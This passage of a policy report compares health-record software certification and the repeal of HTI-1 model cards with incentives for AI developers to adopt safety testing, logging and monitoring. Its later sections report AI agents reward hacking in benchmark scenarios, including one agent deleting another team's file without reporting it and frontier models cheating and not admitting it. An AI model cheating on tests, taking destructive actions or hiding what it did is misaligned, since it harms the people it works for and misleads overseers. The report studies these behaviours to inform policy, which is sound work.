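Jianjing Lin and Keith Joiner later examined 3.5 million of these audits from 2009 to 2015. Hospitals with advanced records had 11.7% lower underpayments than those without, and no more overpayments, according to UMass Amherst's *Study of Medicare Claims Finds Electronic Medical Records Boost Hospital Bottom Lines*. But auditors could easily have missed an exaggerated claim if the hospital had copied supporting notes into the chart. Electronic records probably raised Medicare's bills somewhat, mostly through fuller coding and partly through copying. Stricter enforcement can reduce the copying, but Medicare would have to change its rates to offset the increase from fuller coding.

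### Did vendors block data sharing?

Information blocking means deliberately obstructing the exchange of health records, for example to make it harder for customers to switch vendors.

Certification required software to export summaries for all of a doctor's patients at once. eClinicalWorks's software could not do this, and an employee wrote that he did not think the company wanted "to make it easy to extract tons of patient data". In spring 2015, the certification body found that the software broke the export rule. Around the same time, it passed the software on the drug codes again.

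Halamka and Tripathi dismiss information blocking as a myth and instead blame a lack of groundwork, such as shared rules on consent and on who could exchange what. Private networks such as Carequality and CommonWell were solving these problems because hospitals now needed to coordinate care. Seema Verma, who ran CMS, similarly told KFF Health News that nobody had thought about how the systems would connect.

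These accounts are compatible. If companies share data when it suits their business, as Halamka and Tripathi argue, then a vendor that profits from keeping its customers locked in has a reason not to share. Their argument is stronger at explaining why exchange was difficult even for vendors that wanted it.

Congress accepted that information blocking was happening and banned it in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for software developers. The act also required vendors to test certified products in real use. Halamka and Tripathi would have relied more on the market, with incentives to adopt open standards and government encouragement for networks to connect.

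### Audits, whistleblowers and outside monitors

CMS checked automatically that each applicant was eligible, and from 2013 it also audited some claims before paying them. It selected some at random but relied heavily on targeted audits of claims that looked risky. The inspector general said these audits were missing the kinds of errors found in the sample of 100. A doctor who falsely reports having done a security assessment submits the same "yes" as an honest one, so the claim doesn't look risky. Random audits can catch false claims and also show how common they are.

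Audits are a weak deterrent if the only consequence is repayment. Suppose a doctor falsely claims $18,000, the most Medicare paid in a first year, and has a one-in-ten chance of an audit. On average, the doctor would repay $1,800 and keep the rest. The False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its loss, which raises the expected cost to $5,400, still far below the $18,000 gain. Triple damages alone make cheating unprofitable only if the chance of getting caught is above one in three. The Act also adds a fixed penalty for each false claim, which strengthens the deterrent most when the claims are small.

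Whistleblowers raise that chance. Delaney received about 19% of the eClinicalWorks settlement. Two health professionals at a facility that used NextGen's software received $5.58 million, or 18% of that settlement. All three had worked with the software as customers and noticed faults that the certifiers had missed. But users can see only that a product is faulty. In its complaint, the government describes Delaney's suit as one about bugs and relies on internal company messages for much of the rest.

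Whistleblower lawsuits are also slow. eClinicalWorks settled almost four years after it passed the certification test. The subsidies gave vendors a reason to cheat but also made these lawsuits possible, because a whistleblower can sue this way only over false claims for government money. A mandate with no money attached would not allow such lawsuits.

After settling, eClinicalWorks had to hire an outside software-quality organization for five years. This monitor helped set the company's development standards, assessed how well the company found and fixed faults, and reported to the inspector general every six months. eClinicalWorks chose the monitor, but the inspector general could reject that choice and appoint another. The company also had to give customers corrected software for free and, if they asked, transfer their data to a competitor at no charge. Greenway accepted similar terms.

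A monitor can check throughout the year how a company builds its software, which a one-day test cannot. But monitoring began only after the government had caught the company, so it did nothing about vendors nobody had reported. McDermott advised other vendors to tighten their controls in response to the settlement. The later cases don't show whether vendors followed this advice, because Greenway and NextGen allegedly cheated on the same 2014 criteria before eClinicalWorks settled.

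### Why a fixed test invites cheating

A vendor that knows every test question in advance can build a product that answers those questions and nothing else. Repeating the same test won't expose such a product. AI testing has the same problem, because models can learn the answers to a published test during training.

The certification body's mistake was to use the same 16 drugs in every drug-code test, which let eClinicalWorks prepare for them. Publishing the requirements is reasonable, because honest vendors need to know what to build. If the full list had 10,000 codes and the tester picked one at random, a product that knew only 16 of them would have a 0.16% chance of getting it right.

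Random questions are less likely to catch a product that nearly works. If the software handles 90% of drugs correctly, its chance of passing a test with 16 random drugs is 0.9^16, or about 19%. If it handles 99% correctly, the chance is about 85%. To find rare faults, testers need to ask many more questions or look at what the product does in ordinary use.

eClinicalWorks's business partner noticed the mismatched drug codes during ordinary use. A certifier could have checked a sample of prescriptions from doctors' offices and seen that they had no RxNorm codes. The Leapfrog test of drug ordering likewise examines the systems that hospitals have installed.

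Halamka and Tripathi proposed requiring vendors to read and write medical records on a public server and publishing the results. This would test whether different products can exchange data, which a script run on one vendor's software may not show. But the records would have to keep changing, or vendors could prepare for them too.

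## What happened when record certification was extended to AI tools?

Hospitals buy many of their AI tools from the companies that sell them electronic records. A tool might warn that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or predict which patients will soon return to hospital after discharge. In late 2023 ONC, which runs the certification programme, finalized the HTI-1 rule, which required vendors to disclose how such tools were built and tested. Vendors had to comply from January 2025. In October 2026 ONC finalized HTI-5, which removes the requirement effective December 28. HTI-1 is the closest there has been to a direct test of using record certification to spread an AI safety practice.

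HTI-1 offered no new money and relied on the Medicare penalties that HITECH had created. Hospitals needed certified software to avoid those penalties, and ONC made the AI requirement part of the basic set of functions that this software had to have. Vendors that wanted to keep their hospital customers had little choice but to comply.

### What vendors had to disclose

Vendors had to make 31 pieces of information available to users about each predictive tool they supplied. ONC called these source attributes, and the full set is known as a model card. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a commentary on the rule change, lists the main subjects they cover. The table applies these subjects to an invented sepsis alert.

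| Subject | What the card might contain |
|---|---|
| Who built the tool and who paid for it | The record vendor, from its own funds |
| Purpose and intended patients | Warns nurses about adults on general wards |
| Training data | 400,000 stays at three large city hospitals |
| Validation and performance | Detects 80% of cases at those hospitals; not tested elsewhere |
| Known risks and limits | Less reliable soon after surgery |
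| Maintenance and monitoring | Vendor checks accuracy once a year |

A rural hospital could see from this card that nobody had tested the alert on patients like its own. It could then test the alert before switching it on, ask the vendor for more evidence or choose another product. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the software also had to let selected users add to the attributes or revise them. The hospital could therefore record its own results beside the vendor's.

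The vendor also had to manage each tool's risks and publicly disclose how it did so. But HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could still sell a poor sepsis alert if it described the alert properly and followed a process for managing the risks.

### Why hospitals still needed their own tests

A card contains the vendor's figures, which can be a poor guide to how a tool performs elsewhere. Before HTI-1, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that it performed much worse than Epic had reported. For every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model raised an alert for 181 patients, of whom 22 had sepsis, and missed the other 44 cases.

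The share of alerts that are correct depends partly on the hospital:

share correct = (*d* × *s*) / (*d* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*))

Here *s* is the share of patients who have sepsis, *d* is the share of those cases the model detects, and *f* is the share of other patients who set off a false alarm. In Michigan *s* was 6.6%, *d* was 33% and *f* was 17%, so about 12% of alerts were correct. At a hospital where only 3% of patients had sepsis, about one in 18 of the same model's alerts would be correct, and nurses might well start ignoring them. The vendor can't print the share of correct alerts on a card, because it differs between hospitals.

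Epic overhauled the model in 2022 after criticism of its false alarms, according to the health news site STAT. That was more than two years before vendors had to provide model cards, so in this case outside testing and bad publicity seem to have been enough to prompt the change.

Many hospitals don't run such tests. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals had predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% used models from their record vendor, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. The answers are self-reported, and a hospital that ran one quick check could answer yes.

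Hospitals were more likely to test models if they built some of their own, had high profit margins or belonged to a larger group. Small independent hospitals were less likely to have their own test results, so they had the most to gain from a card, but they probably also had the fewest people who could interpret one.

Two examples in a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026) show where a card would help and where it might not. One algorithm, which hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, treated past healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients had less access to care and so lower costs, and the algorithm passed over many who were seriously ill. A buyer who knew that the algorithm predicted costs could have spotted the problem. The other tool predicted which patients would miss appointments at the University of California San Francisco,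 so that clinics could double-book those slots. Clinics double-booked patients from poor and marginalized groups more often as a result. An accurate card might not have prevented this, because much of the harm came from how clinics used the predictions.

### Why ONC wanted to drop the cards

In December 2025, less than a year after the model card requirement took effect, ONC proposed to remove it. The HTI-5 proposal would have cut 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven, including the decision support criterion that contained the requirement.

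The proposal, in the Federal Register, relies heavily on complaints from vendors, who told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes during care. This is plausible, given office visits of about 12 minutes, but vendors also had an interest in ending the requirement. ONC added that it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened or edited even one attribute. It also found no public evidence that the cards had led a hospital to drop a bad algorithm or test one on local data.

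ONC does not report any attempt to count how often people opened the model cards. The same proposal does cite vendors' usage figures for a different requirement, under which doctors check incoming medication lists against their own. Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications, 7 million allergies and 40 million diagnoses and other problems. Without a similar count for model cards, we can't tell whether anyone used them.

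When ONC adopted HTI-1, it estimated that the rule could save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone. It expected hospitals to read the cards, choose more sensitive sepsis models and catch more cases. In the proposal, ONC said it had found no research showing that the cards had improved hospitals' choices, and concluded that the benefits were not appearing. But researchers had had less than a year to collect, analyse and publish data, and most of the ten-year forecast period was still to come.

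Vendors' stronger complaint was that HTI-1 applied to companies that sold certified records but not to the many other technology companies selling similar AI tools to hospitals. A vendor that had to document its sepsis alert could lose business to a competitor that did not have to. This is an argument for covering the competitor too, but ONC conceded that it lacked the authority to treat all these companies alike, so only Congress or another agency could have done that.

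Some of the burden had little to do with safety. Certified software had to support predictive tools that used any item in a national list of health data, including the type of phone number a patient had given. Vendors called this costly and of doubtful value, and ONC proposed to shorten the list, which it could have done while keeping the model cards.

Politics also mattered. When ONC adopted HTI-1, it cited two of President Biden's executive orders, on AI safety and racial equity. President Trump revoked both in January 2025 and ordered agencies to reconsider rules that hindered American leadership in AI. ONC cited that order as a reason for removing the requirement, so it might have done so even if hospitals had been using the cards.

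### The objections, and the final rule

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed the change in February 2026. His office had begun asking hospitals about their algorithms in August 2022. Many replied that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased, and said that important details about the models were proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. Bonta argued in his letter that ONC should improve the cards if providers find them hard to use.

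The inquiry began more than two years before the cards were available, so it is better evidence that hospitals lacked information than that the cards supplied it. Bonta also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. But people often approve of labels they never read, and the respondents were members of a group that promotes responsible AI.

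The coalition had also put its own model cards into use at 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente. This is firmer evidence of demand, but it slightly weakens the case for a mandate, because hospitals that can get cards voluntarily would have had many of them without HTI-1. The mandate would have made more difference at hospitals with less influence over their vendors.

A card is also only as reliable as the information the vendor puts in it. Bonta mentions a healthcare AI company that settled with the Texas attorney general over false claims about its products. HTI-1 required vendors to describe their own tools, so it shared some of the weakness of the Meaningful Use attestations.

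According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on model cards opposed removing them. Some commenters pointed out that the cards were really meant for a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, not for clinicians in the middle of a shift. These teams could read a card before buying a tool and later compare the vendor's promises with the results. If so, the number of clinicians who open a card would be a poor measure of its value, because a card that 20 people at a hospital read once could be more useful than one that doctors opened every day.

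ONC acknowledged that transparency was valuable but removed the requirement. Nonalgorithmic summarizes ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. The first reason doesn't address the point about purchasing teams. The last leaves a gap, because many tools inside record systems fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and a rule against discrimination would not catch a sepsis alert that was equally bad for everyone.

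ONC backed down on much of the rest of its proposal. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule cut 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. The rule kept privacy and security criteria that the proposal would have removed. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed the changes and ONC's decision to abandon some of its proposals.

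The government expects HTI-5 to save $108.1 million a year indefinitely. At the 7% discount rate it used, those savings are worth about $1.5 billion today ($108.1 million / 0.07). Dropping the model cards accounts for only part of that total, which covers all of HTI-5's changes. The earlier $3 billion estimate covered sepsis alone. If that estimate was roughly right, removing the cards will cost more than it saves. However, ONC no longer believes the estimate, and nobody has tested either figure.

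### What could HTI-1 have shown in under two years?

HTI-1 shows that certification can quickly put a new AI requirement into widely used products. Vendors had about a year between the final rule and the deadline, whereas hospitals had taken decades to adopt electronic records. The requirement could spread this fast largely because HITECH had already made nearly every hospital dependent on certified software. No certification programme like this covers frontier AI developers, so a government would have to build one first.

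It is harder to tell whether the cards made patients safer, because any effect could be slow to appear. A hospital might review its AI tools only when a contract comes up for renewal, and a better sepsis alert would then need months of use before deaths or costs changed measurably. In the study by Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, hospitals took more than a year to see any net benefit from the record functions they already had. Even a well-run evaluation of HTI-1 might have found no effect by the end of 2026.

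ONC could have learned other things much sooner. Vendors could have counted how often purchasing teams opened the cards. Later results from the survey that Nong and colleagues used could have shown whether more hospitals were testing their tools, with the 2023 figures of 61% and 44% as a baseline. A rise alone would not show that HTI-1 was responsible, because interest in AI was growing anyway. But researchers could have compared how much testing rose for certified vendors' tools and for similar tools from companies the rule did not cover. If it had risen more for the certified vendors' tools, the cards would be a likely cause.

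Records of what happens after an AI tool makes a recommendation can be more informative than a description of the tool. Medicare's WISeR pilot uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in six states, and pays the vendors partly from savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic describes records of the pilot that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, which raised the overall approval rate to 84%. A model card written before the pilot could have included how the vendor was paid, but not how often clinicians would disagree with its tool.

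From December 28, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its contract. Large hospital groups can probably insist on this more easily than small hospitals. Hospitals may also get some help from the Joint Commission, which accredits them and has introduced its own AI certification. Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* that the Commission's leaders say the scheme should work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems.

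The repeal is another test of whether anyone valued the cards. ONC justified cutting several older criteria by arguing that vendors would keep the functions because their customers used them. If vendors still produce full model cards in 2027, hospitals are probably asking for them. If the cards disappear, hospitals may have had no use for them, or the hospitals that did may have had too little bargaining power to keep them. Comparing large hospital groups with small independent hospitals would help show which explanation is right.

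## Do AI developers hold back on safety tooling for the reasons hospitals did?

Frontier developers have never had a certification programme like the one for health records, so their current practices give some idea of how far safety tooling spreads without one. Several American states and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish safety documents, but until recently developers mostly decided for themselves what to test, record and study.

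### How far has safety tooling spread?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine AI companies up to June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

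Evaluation is common among the leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, which covers internal and external tests. Meta received a D+, xAI a D- and the other four an F. The experts found that none of the nine had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model could help people cause harm, and that almost none had a truly independent review of its tests.

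Less is publicly known about logging. OpenAI told the institute that an automated monitor reads the full conversations of its standard internal coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code for its staff. At least one other company said it keeps all inputs and outputs from internal use for 30 days or more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have teams working on interpretability. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, described a safety centre with at least ten technical staff, who worked on immediate product safety.

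The experts relied on what companies publish and on survey answers from five of the nine, and they could not verify either. A low grade may therefore reflect poor disclosure more than poor practice. The risk assessment grades are more relevant here than the overall grades, which also cover matters that have little to do with safety tooling, such as military contracts and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

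Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, measured disclosure directly by checking 13 companies against 100 indicators. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the average score was 37 in October 2023. It rose to 58 the following year and fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes in the scoring. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added indicators, made several others stricter and scored some companies for the first time. The models scored in 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, are also now old. Still, the scores don't show voluntary disclosure steadily improving. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) likewise describes uneven progress among 13 organizations and warns that companies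 increasingly share information in private.

These two indices cover what companies do or disclose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how their models behave. One of its 17 benchmarks tests for reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a file another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

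Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, with repeated runs of each, and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated. It keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The results ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%:

| Developer | Risk assessment grade (July 2026) | Share of runs in which its models cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
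| Anthropic | C+ | 4.1% (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Opus 5) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 18.6% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | D- | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Three companies with the same grade for risk assessment produced models with very different results, and the results for Google's models alone differ by more than 50 percentage points. A company's grade is evidently a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. Similarly, hospitals that bought the same record system got very different scores on the drug-ordering test.

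Small differences between models' scores mean little. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for most of the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

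A model that scores low in these scenarios may still cheat often elsewhere. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. NIST, the US standards agency, says evaluators still need to develop and standardize methods for finding and preventing cheating in agent tests.

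### Can developers afford it?

The hospitals' reasons for delay apply to frontier developers to different degrees:

| Why hospitals delayed | Does it apply to frontier developers? |
|---|---|
| A system cost a large share of the budget | Mostly no, but computing power and staff time are scarce |
| Much of the benefit went to others | Yes, though less for some practices |
| The benefits were uncertain | Yes |
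| Systems could not exchange records | No, but developers lack agreed measures of safety |
| Installation slowed down work | Partly, and a late release costs more |

An advanced record system cost roughly a sixth of what the average hospital spent in a year, but money does not seem to be the main obstacle for frontier AI developers. Anthropic outscored Meta and Google DeepMind on safety practices, although Meta and DeepMind's parent company are much larger. xAI received a failing score for its safety practices despite having raised billions of dollars.

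The scarce resource is computing power, or compute, because a chip that runs a safety experiment can't train the next model at the same time. Arbel compares this with the tax credit for rare-disease drugs. Drug companies already had enough money, and the credit changed what they spent it on.

The best-known example is OpenAI, which in 2023 pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team that studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. According to Arbel, the team ended up with only 1% to 2%. Haykel recounts in *AI Security Tax Incentives* that OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after the pledge and that both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to new products.

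It isn't clear what that 1% to 2% is a share of. The pledge covered a fixed amount of compute, so its share of the total would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more chips. If OpenAI's compute had tripled within the year, the promised amount would have been about 7% of the new total, still several times what the team reportedly received. Leike's complaint supports the claim of a shortfall, but not its exact size. Haykel and Arbel both tell the story to support tax credits for safety research. It concerns one team at one company, and OpenAI had other people working on safety.

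The company's priorities may have changed since. In an August 2026 interview quoted by the blog thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. He gave no percentage in the quoted remarks, so nobody can compare the shift with the 2023 pledge.

### Do the benefits go to other people?

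Hospitals paid for electronic records while insurers kept much of the savings. AI developers face a similar problem because they pay for safety tooling while others get much of the benefit. The attacks by Claude models on outside companies showed that the harm can fall on companies other than the developer. Haykel makes the same economic argument for subsidizing safety research.

But the private benefit varies widely between practices. A customer who pays for a coding agent doesn't want it to delete a colleague's files, so a developer that reduces cheating also gets a better product. Very few customers will notice whether a developer has tested how much its model helps with biological weapons. Most victims of a biological attack would not be the developer's customers, and they have no way to pay for the test. If developers respond to their own interests, they should underinvest more in tests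 for rare disasters than in tests for everyday faults. The lack of controlled trials up to June 2026 is consistent with this, although such trials are also slow and require human volunteers.

### Is safety tooling worth having?

Some hospitals delayed adopting electronic records because they doubted the records would help or expected better products soon. Developers have similar reasons for doubt. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers publish results from tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), but it is hard to tell whether training has made the model safer or taught it to do well on those tests. Arbel notes that scores on many safety benchmarks also rise as models become more capable in general, so a company can present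 gains in capability as gains in safety.

One of the experts behind the AI Safety Index criticized interpretability on the grounds that "detection is not prevention," meaning that finding a dangerous pattern inside a model doesn't remove it. How mature interpretability methods are matters most for deciding whether to require them by law.

A hospital that waited kept using paper charts for a few more years. An AI developer that waits for better safety tools will usually keep building more capable models, so the risk grows in the meantime. Waiting may still suit the developer, because outsiders bear much of that risk and a rival may publish the better tool first. Hospitals had a similar reason to let their neighbours adopt electronic records first.

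### What standards are missing?

Unlike electronic health records, AI safety tools are just as useful when other organizations have incompatible software. OpenAI can monitor its own agents regardless of which tools Google uses, so AI developers lack one of the reasons hospitals had to delay adoption.

Developers lack agreement on how to measure danger and how much is too much. The Future of Life Institute found that even companies with published safety frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't tell which results would make a company strengthen its safeguards. A developer with excellent tests therefore has trouble proving its tests are better than a competitor's. Cotra worries that people are already planning for outside groups to "verify" and "audit" companies' safety claims before companies make standard claims that anyone could check.

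Confidentiality is a smaller problem. Google DeepMind told the institute that it did not log outside evaluators' prompts or the model's replies before releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro, which protects the evaluators' test questions. Privacy laws similarly made electronic records less attractive to hospitals.

### Why delay costs developers more than disruption

Safety tooling doesn't have to disrupt AI developers' work as much as electronic records disrupted doctors', because software can record and review what agents do while engineers keep working. Having to delay a model until the tests are finished is a larger burden.

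The earlier examples compared the developer's private benefit, *b*, with the cost of the tooling, *c*. With a cost of delay, *d*, the developer adopts only if:

*b* > *c* + *d*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra month of testing costs $20 million and saves the developer $50 million by preventing later problems. The developer would do the testing if it didn't delay the release. But releasing the model a month late costs another $100 million in profit, $80 million of it from customers who choose a rival and $20 million from sales that start later. The total cost is $120 million, so the developer skips the testing, and would still skip it if the government paid the whole $20 million.

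If every developer had to delay by a month, none would lose customers to a rival. The cost would fall to $40 million, and testing would be worthwhile. But if foreign developers were exempt and took a quarter of the customers who would otherwise have switched, the cost would rise by $20 million to $60 million, and the developer would again prefer to skip the test.

A hospital that spent a year installing electronic health records might lose some income, but its competitors were unlikely to take over its market during that year.

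Developers' safety promises show how much they worry about rivals. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Its 2026 policy promises a delay only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind committed in its first framework to putting a model on hold in certain cases, said in its second that it might, and makes no such commitment in the current one. Meta replaced an instruction to stop with one to develop "with mitigations". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

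The timing of tests fits the same explanation. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after many of its staff had begun using the model. Haykel mentions reports that OpenAI rushed its evaluations of GPT-4o in 2024 to stay ahead of competitors. A later internal analysis found that the model exceeded the company's limit for harmful persuasion.

Competition isn't always the only reason a developer weakens a promise. Anthropic argued that pausing unilaterally could be counterproductive, because the overall danger also depends on what less careful developers do. That could be true, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument.

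### Few companies, home-made tools and foreign rivals

More than 4,000 general hospitals could claim HITECH payments, whereas the AI Safety Index covers nine companies. A government can negotiate with nine companies individually, but learning whether a policy had worked would be much harder, because researchers could not compare thousands of subsidized companies with hundreds of unsubsidized ones.

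Hospitals bought finished products from vendors, so certifying one product could affect hundreds of buyers. Frontier developers build most of their safety tools themselves and adapt them to their own models. A certifier would have to examine how each company works, which is closer to what the outside monitor did at eClinicalWorks than to a one-day software test. Outside evaluators are a partial exception, because several developers can use the same one.

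Practices also change quickly. In the July index, one expert complained that Anthropic had no independent audit. By October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. In November, Anthropic published a trial of how much Mythos 5.2 helped people with biological research. A list of required AI safety practices that stayed fixed for three years, about as long as Stage 1 of Meaningful Use lasted, would probably be out of date for most of that time.

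American AI developers compete with Chinese developers for customers, a pressure that American hospitals mostly don't face. Haykel argues that the government's wish to stay ahead of other countries adds to the commercial pressure to put capabilities first. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they would support the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would do so only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

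Foreign companies aren't always less careful. The three companies that failed the index come from the United States, China and Europe, and Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI.

### Do customers, courts and reputation already reward safety?

A subsidy might mostly pay for safety tooling that developers were going to adopt anyway. The best evidence of this is what the leading companies did in the second half of 2026. Altman said that OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. No subsidy paid for any of this, and the companies gave up time, which they should be most reluctant to lose if the argument about racing is right.

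Developers also buy evaluations voluntarily, as Gray Swan's private business shows. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, despite doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests all came from these two companies. This could be because their customers want reliable agents, but the tests can't show why a developer fixed a fault.

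However, some of the recent improvement may be a response to what governments had done or might do next, as well as to the market. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Anthropic announced METR's access after signing a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators.

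Lawsuits provide another incentive. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they say chatbots contributed to, and the index cites a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Lawsuits work best when a victim can identify the harm and trace it to a company. They are less useful against a disaster that would cost more than the company could pay. They may also discourage logging, because a detailed log can become evidence, as eClinicalWorks's internal messages did.

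A company's reputation depends on whether people can see what it does. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and other outside groups. Of the findings, 179 pointed to a significant risk in an identifiable company or model. For 154 of these (86%), there was no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company.

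That figure probably overstates how often companies ignored the findings. The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly described it and said which finding had prompted it, so quiet repairs would not count. But customers can't tell a company that quietly made a repair from one that ignored the warning, so they can't reward the first or punish the second.

Market incentives seem strongest for faults that users notice and weakest for rare dangers to everyone else. They also seem to vary between companies. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in the index, so competition and the risk of lawsuits were evidently not enough to keep its safety practices on par with those of the leading companies.

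### Smaller firms look more like hospitals

Thousands of smaller companies build products on other developers' models or train modest models of their own. Like a three-doctor practice, such a company may have nobody who can design an evaluation or interpret the results. It would usually buy a logging or testing tool instead of building one, so price, ease of use and technical help would matter more to it than they do to OpenAI. It also relies on its supplier. Gray Swan's cheating test included four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. A small firm that builds an agent on one of them starts with that problem and probably has few people to fix it.

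Evidence about small firms' practices is scarce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organizations are adopting policies on responsible AI, but unevenly and more slowly than AI itself is spreading. The report adds that it is often unclear whether a system's developer or its buyer should be accountable for the results. Many hospitals told California's attorney general that they relied on vendors' assurances, and a small firm might similarly, and reasonably, assume that its supplier has done the testing.

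Small companies can still disclose well. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted reports on their own models. They included Writer and AI21 Labs, which are far smaller than Google or Amazon, while the index team had to write Anthropic's report. Both of the smaller companies sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. But both specialise in AI, and a shop or clinic that adds a chatbot to its website has much less expertise. Practical help like that from HITECH's regional centres could matter as much to such businesses as money.

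## What would tax credits, grants and government contracts buy?

Leading AI developers lack computing power and time more than money, so a subsidy would have to change how they use the resources they already have. The most specific American plan for such a subsidy is *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo that the technology advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in March 2025. It proposes a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development.

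To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before and publish its findings, with sensitive parts removed. It would also need a public scaling policy, which sets out how it will manage risks as its models become more capable. The Treasury and the IRS would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

Eight fields of research would qualify: alignment, safety, security, transparency (which includes interpretability), governance, data privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration. Some of these overlap with ordinary product design. A developer that studies how people work with its coding assistant, for example, will probably sell a better assistant. The credit would do little to encourage logging. A new monitoring method might count as research, but storing and reviewing transcripts is a running cost.

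Requiring a scaling policy would change little at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already have one. The memo's condition might stop them from withdrawing their policies, but it would not stop them from weakening the promises in them, as several developers have done.

### What the credit would cost

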